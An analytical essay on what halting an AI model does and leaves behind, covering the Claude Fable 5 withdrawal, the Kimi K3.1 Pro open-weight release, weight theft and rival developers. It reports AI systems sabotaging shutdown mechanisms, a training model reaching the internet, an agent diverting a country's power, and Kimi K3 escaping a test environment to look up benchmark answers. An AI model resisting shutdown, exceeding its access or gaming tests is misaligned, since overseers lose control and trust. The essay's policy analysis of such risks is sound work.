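Halting work on an AI model removes less of the hazard than shutting down a reactor, which can no longer explode once operators have cooled and emptied it. A paused model is still as capable as when engineers last saved it, and anyone with access to the file and enough computers can run it.

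A railway accident in Quebec shows the danger of stopping something without securing it. On the evening of July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions, and the air pressure slowly leaked out. Just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the center of town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

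Perez points out that regulators responded with rules about trains that had already stopped. For example, railways had to keep unauthorized people out of unattended locomotives, and could no longer leave a locomotive unattended on a main track with loaded tank cars of dangerous goods. A developer that pauses a model needs similar rules. It has to know where every copy of the weights is, limit who can open them, and make sure no other team starts a job from one.

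### How much a halt leaves behind

The amount left to secure depends on how far the weights and the model's output have spread:

| Stage | What a halt stops | What remains | Who could still act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Further changes to the weights, and any actions the model takes during training | Saved copies, and anything the model has already sent out | The developer, by resuming |
| Stored weights | New jobs that use the weights, if the developer locks the files | The files themselves | Staff with access, or a thief |
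| Internal use | The model's work on the developer's computers | Code it has written, tasks it has scheduled, and models it has helped to train | Staff who rely on that work, and outsiders whose systems it reached |
| Hosted release | New requests from users | Answers that users already have, and the weights | Users, rivals who trained on the answers, and the developer |
| Open-weight release | Downloads from the developer's own page | Every copy that someone has downloaded or modified | Anyone with a copy and enough computers |
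| Theft | At most, further thefts | The stolen copy | The thief, and anyone the thief gives it to |

A theft could happen at any stage before publication. It comes last here because a halt can do the least about it.

During pre-training, a model processes data but takes no actions, so a pause leaves little behind except the saved weights. A pause in later training can leave more behind, because the model may be using tools. In September 2026, a model being trained at OpenAI got onto the internet and sent a message to an outside chatbot long before OpenAI ended the run.

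Perez notes that a halted agent may leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and someone has to close each one separately. In one of Perez's hypotheticals, an agent that allocates a country's electricity diverts power to its own computers and knocks out the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. Switching off the agent does not restore the water immediately, because the plants take days to recover.

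An agent might also work against the halt. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs in order to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. The situations were artificial, and the rate was only about 16 percent in a separate set of more realistic scenarios. Still, a developer cannot rely on telling a model to stop. Perez recommends putting the stop in the ordinary software around the model, where staff can revoke its passwords, close its accounts or cut its connections regardless of what it writes.

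A model used internally can leave behind flaws that are hard to find. Claude models write most of Anthropic's new code. If the company discovered that one of them had been inserting subtle flaws, it could switch the model off in minutes, but would then have to search months of its code for them.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A developer that offers a model only as a hosted service can withdraw it after release. Anthropic did so very quickly in June 2026, when the US government objected to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems.

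Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that it had found a way around the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials tried for hours early on Friday to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model and failed. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) states that the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

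Anthropic says the model was available to hundreds of millions of people and that the company cut them all off within five hours of the order. The argument over whether to do so had taken most of a day.

Restoring the models took almost three weeks. The government did not accept Anthropic's first changes. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, asked for further changes. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos again, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company's new filter blocked Amazon's method in more than 99 percent of cases. The new filter also blocked more harmless coding requests than the old one.

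OpenAI decided for itself when to restart after its pause in August, but Anthropic could not. The offshore rule at least assigns that decision to one person and requires it in writing. In Anthropic's case, the heads of several agencies approved the changes one after another, and it seems nobody had settled beforehand what they would need to see before approving them.

Users kept whatever code or descriptions of software flaws they had obtained from Fable in the three days before the withdrawal. Anthropic could at least search for misuse afterward, because it had required customers to let it retain their Fable data for 30 days. The weights stayed on Anthropic's computers, so it could bring the model back. The order covered Anthropic's foreign staff but apparently left its American staff free to keep using both models.

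It is also unclear how much danger the withdrawal removed while it lasted. Amazon's report included one working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to at least eight other models, five of them its own, and all of them could do it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but cybersecurity experts made a similar point in an open letter to the administration. If they were right, anyone who wanted such a demonstration could have used a different model.

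The administration seems to have worried about more than that one demonstration. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. If the danger was that someone might eventually bypass all of Fable's safeguards and use its full capabilities, withdrawing the model did remove that danger temporarily.

### Publishing the weights

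Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, made its model Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its own apps and servers on October 23, 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the full weights by November 4, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that anyone could download them from Hugging Face.

The model has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model takes far more equipment, but Huawei has announced that its AI computers can run it.

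Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight releases one-directional, since a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. It can publish a corrected version if it finds a flaw, but nobody has to install it. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set more cautious limits before publishing weights than before a hosted release. They wrote the framework jointly with Z.AI, which publishes the weights of its own models, so they are not hostile to open weights.

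The safeguards in an open model may not last either. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defenses, and found that none of the 21 kept its safety training once someone could modify it. These models were far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Modifying the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, as Tse and colleagues point out, so fewer people could do it. But one group that succeeded could share the altered version with everyone else. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) urges developers to build more durable protections into the models themselves, but describes the methods as still early-stage.

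Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's dangerous abilities by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data, as Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the published model solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material included and 33.3 percent for the previous model, Kimi K3. Removing the material therefore offset only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

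The best time to halt Kimi K3.1 Pro was in the 12 days between its hosted release and the deadline for publishing its weights. Kimi K3 had a similar interval between its hosted release on July 16 and its weights deadline on July 27. The British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, used it well, publishing their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, four days before the deadline. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations.

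The assessment was preliminary and covered only a few tests, but it shows that outsiders can learn something useful in a week. Some problems take longer to appear. In August, according to Constantin, Kimi K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up benchmark answers online. By then the deadline for publishing its weights had passed.

The permanence of open weights is also one of their main attractions. Businesses that relied on Fable lost it in an evening, which cannot happen to a business running its own copy of a model. Hugging Face's staff relied on a downloaded model to analyze the July break-in. Researchers can also study open weights in ways that a hosted service does not allow. Blocking publication would prevent people from getting these benefits, and the irreversibility of publication is not enough to justify that.

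### Theft and imitation

A developer that keeps its weights private may still have them stolen. When Anthropic (2026) announced the February revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it quoted a report by the research organization RAND on protecting weights. The strictest standard in that report is meant to stop the most important operations of the most capable hacking organizations. RAND considered meeting it "currently not possible" and thought companies would probably need help from the national security community to do so.

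Pausing work does not make a model's weights harder to steal, and a thief would not abide by the pause. If a developer pauses after training, the finished weights remain in storage, where they may stay valuable for months. A developer that doubts it can protect a model from theft therefore has a reason to stop before training it.

Someone can also misuse or imitate a model without taking its weights. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists concern about unauthorized Chinese access among the reported reasons for the June order. That access may not have involved theft, and if it was through Anthropic's hosted service, withdrawing the model would have ended it. But a rival with access to a hosted model can collect its answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. A Just Security article critical of Chinese AI accuses Chinese developers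 of doing this to US models. Withdrawing the original would stop them from collecting more answers, but they could keep training on those they had.

### Rival developers

Even if nobody steals or imitates a model, other developers may independently build one that is just as capable. How much a developer gains by halting alone depends partly on how far behind the others are.

The gap between open-weight and leading closed models is fairly short in cybersecurity. An AISI analysis quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026) found that recent open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI (2026) reached a similar result for one of the same models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, whose cyber abilities in June 2026 were comparable to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

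If that gap persists, a developer that withheld a dangerous model could expect a similar one to be available for anyone to download in about half a year. Another closed developer might release one even sooner. However, if Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, these figures understate the effect of withholding a model. A halt before the hosted release would slow those developers too, because they would have no answers from the model to copy.

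Anthropic relied on similar reasoning about rivals in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its announcement did not mention pausing. Anthropic explained that its old policy had required stricter safeguards as models became more capable, and that a single company might be unable to achieve some of the later ones, such as protecting weights from the most capable hackers. It had hoped that governments would help coordinate these safeguards by the time companies needed them, but governments had been slow to act, and US politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth.

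A company that promised to stop until it had a safeguard that was impossible to build might never restart, while its competitors carried on without the safeguard. Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Critics of the decision can point to Anthropic's own record. The company counts it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023, so one developer's commitment can influence the others. A pause is much harder to copy than a framework, and Anthropic did not pause when OpenAI did in August. But OpenAI paused for two weeks and still released Astra the following month, which weakens the claim that no leading developer can stop alone without falling behind. Competition is a strong argument against an open-ended pause but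 a fairly weak one against a pause of a few weeks.

Making a promise to pause depend on what rivals do also creates a problem. The promise lapses when a competitor is about to overtake the developer, which is when the developer is most tempted to keep going.

Many people at the leading companies nevertheless agree that no company can slow down alone. The employees who called in July 2026 for an international ability to control the pace of development blamed "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The dilemma is that all the companies might be safer if they slowed down together, but any company or country that slowed down alone could lose its position.

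Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the employees' statement. On September 12 he went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Perez summarizes. The essay proposed that developers accept embedded outside evaluators and coordinate checkpoints based on what their models can do. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day, and OpenAI's chief executive committed the company to accepting evaluators.

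Embedded evaluators could help with the prisoner's dilemma by giving each company some assurance that the others had stopped. Perez objects that the proposals deal with the pace of development and leave open who may stop a system that is already running. The proposals also depend on who joins. Less than two months after the essay, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A government can sometimes get several developers to hold back at once. In June 2026, while Fable was offline, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 under protest at the US government's request. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 the next month. The US government can keep American companies from overtaking one another during a halt but has much less influence over Chinese ones.

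### When halting alone is enough

Rivals mostly don't affect the hazards a developer creates with its own equipment. Once OpenAI shut down its unsafe tests in July, its agents could no longer use them to attack anyone, whatever other companies were doing. The same is true of a poorly protected store of weights, or a misaligned model in training such as the one OpenAI abandoned in September. Other developers may have similar problems, but those are separate sources of accidents.

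If five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a serious accident this year, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If one developer halts and the rest continue, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. Withdrawing one model does less against an attacker who needs help from only one of five equally capable models, because four remain and the attacker is about as likely to succeed as before.

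Moonshot faced the problem of rival models when it cut hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro. By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test, nearly five points more than Moonshot's published model. An attacker could download DeepSeek's model instead. Withdrawing a well-protected model could increase the danger slightly if it drives people to one with weaker safeguards.

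Halting an industrial job can also move the work elsewhere. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the US government imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling, and Perez notes that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico. A rig that leaves can no longer spill oil there, so people on the Gulf coast are safer even if it drills somewhere else. An AI model can do harm far from where it was built, so a halt protects people much less if the work moves to another developer.

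A delay can still help if somebody uses the time. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The company gave about 50 organizations early access to strengthen their defenses, and released Fable to the public two months later. Flaws repaired during those months stay repaired after rivals catch up. Preparing for a new biological weapon would probably take much longer, so a delay of the same length would achieve less.

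A halt right loses force each time someone copies the weights or collects a model's answers, so its timing matters more than its breadth. An employee who can only postpone a publication the day before it happens may prevent more harm than one who can shut down the whole company the day after. The point-of-no-return test applies the same reasoning to publication, but smaller copying steps matter too. A developer could also let staff hold back a model before it moves to a less secure system or becomes available to customers. A halt of a few days at either point would be far less disruptive than stopping all the company's work, and there would still be few copies to track down.
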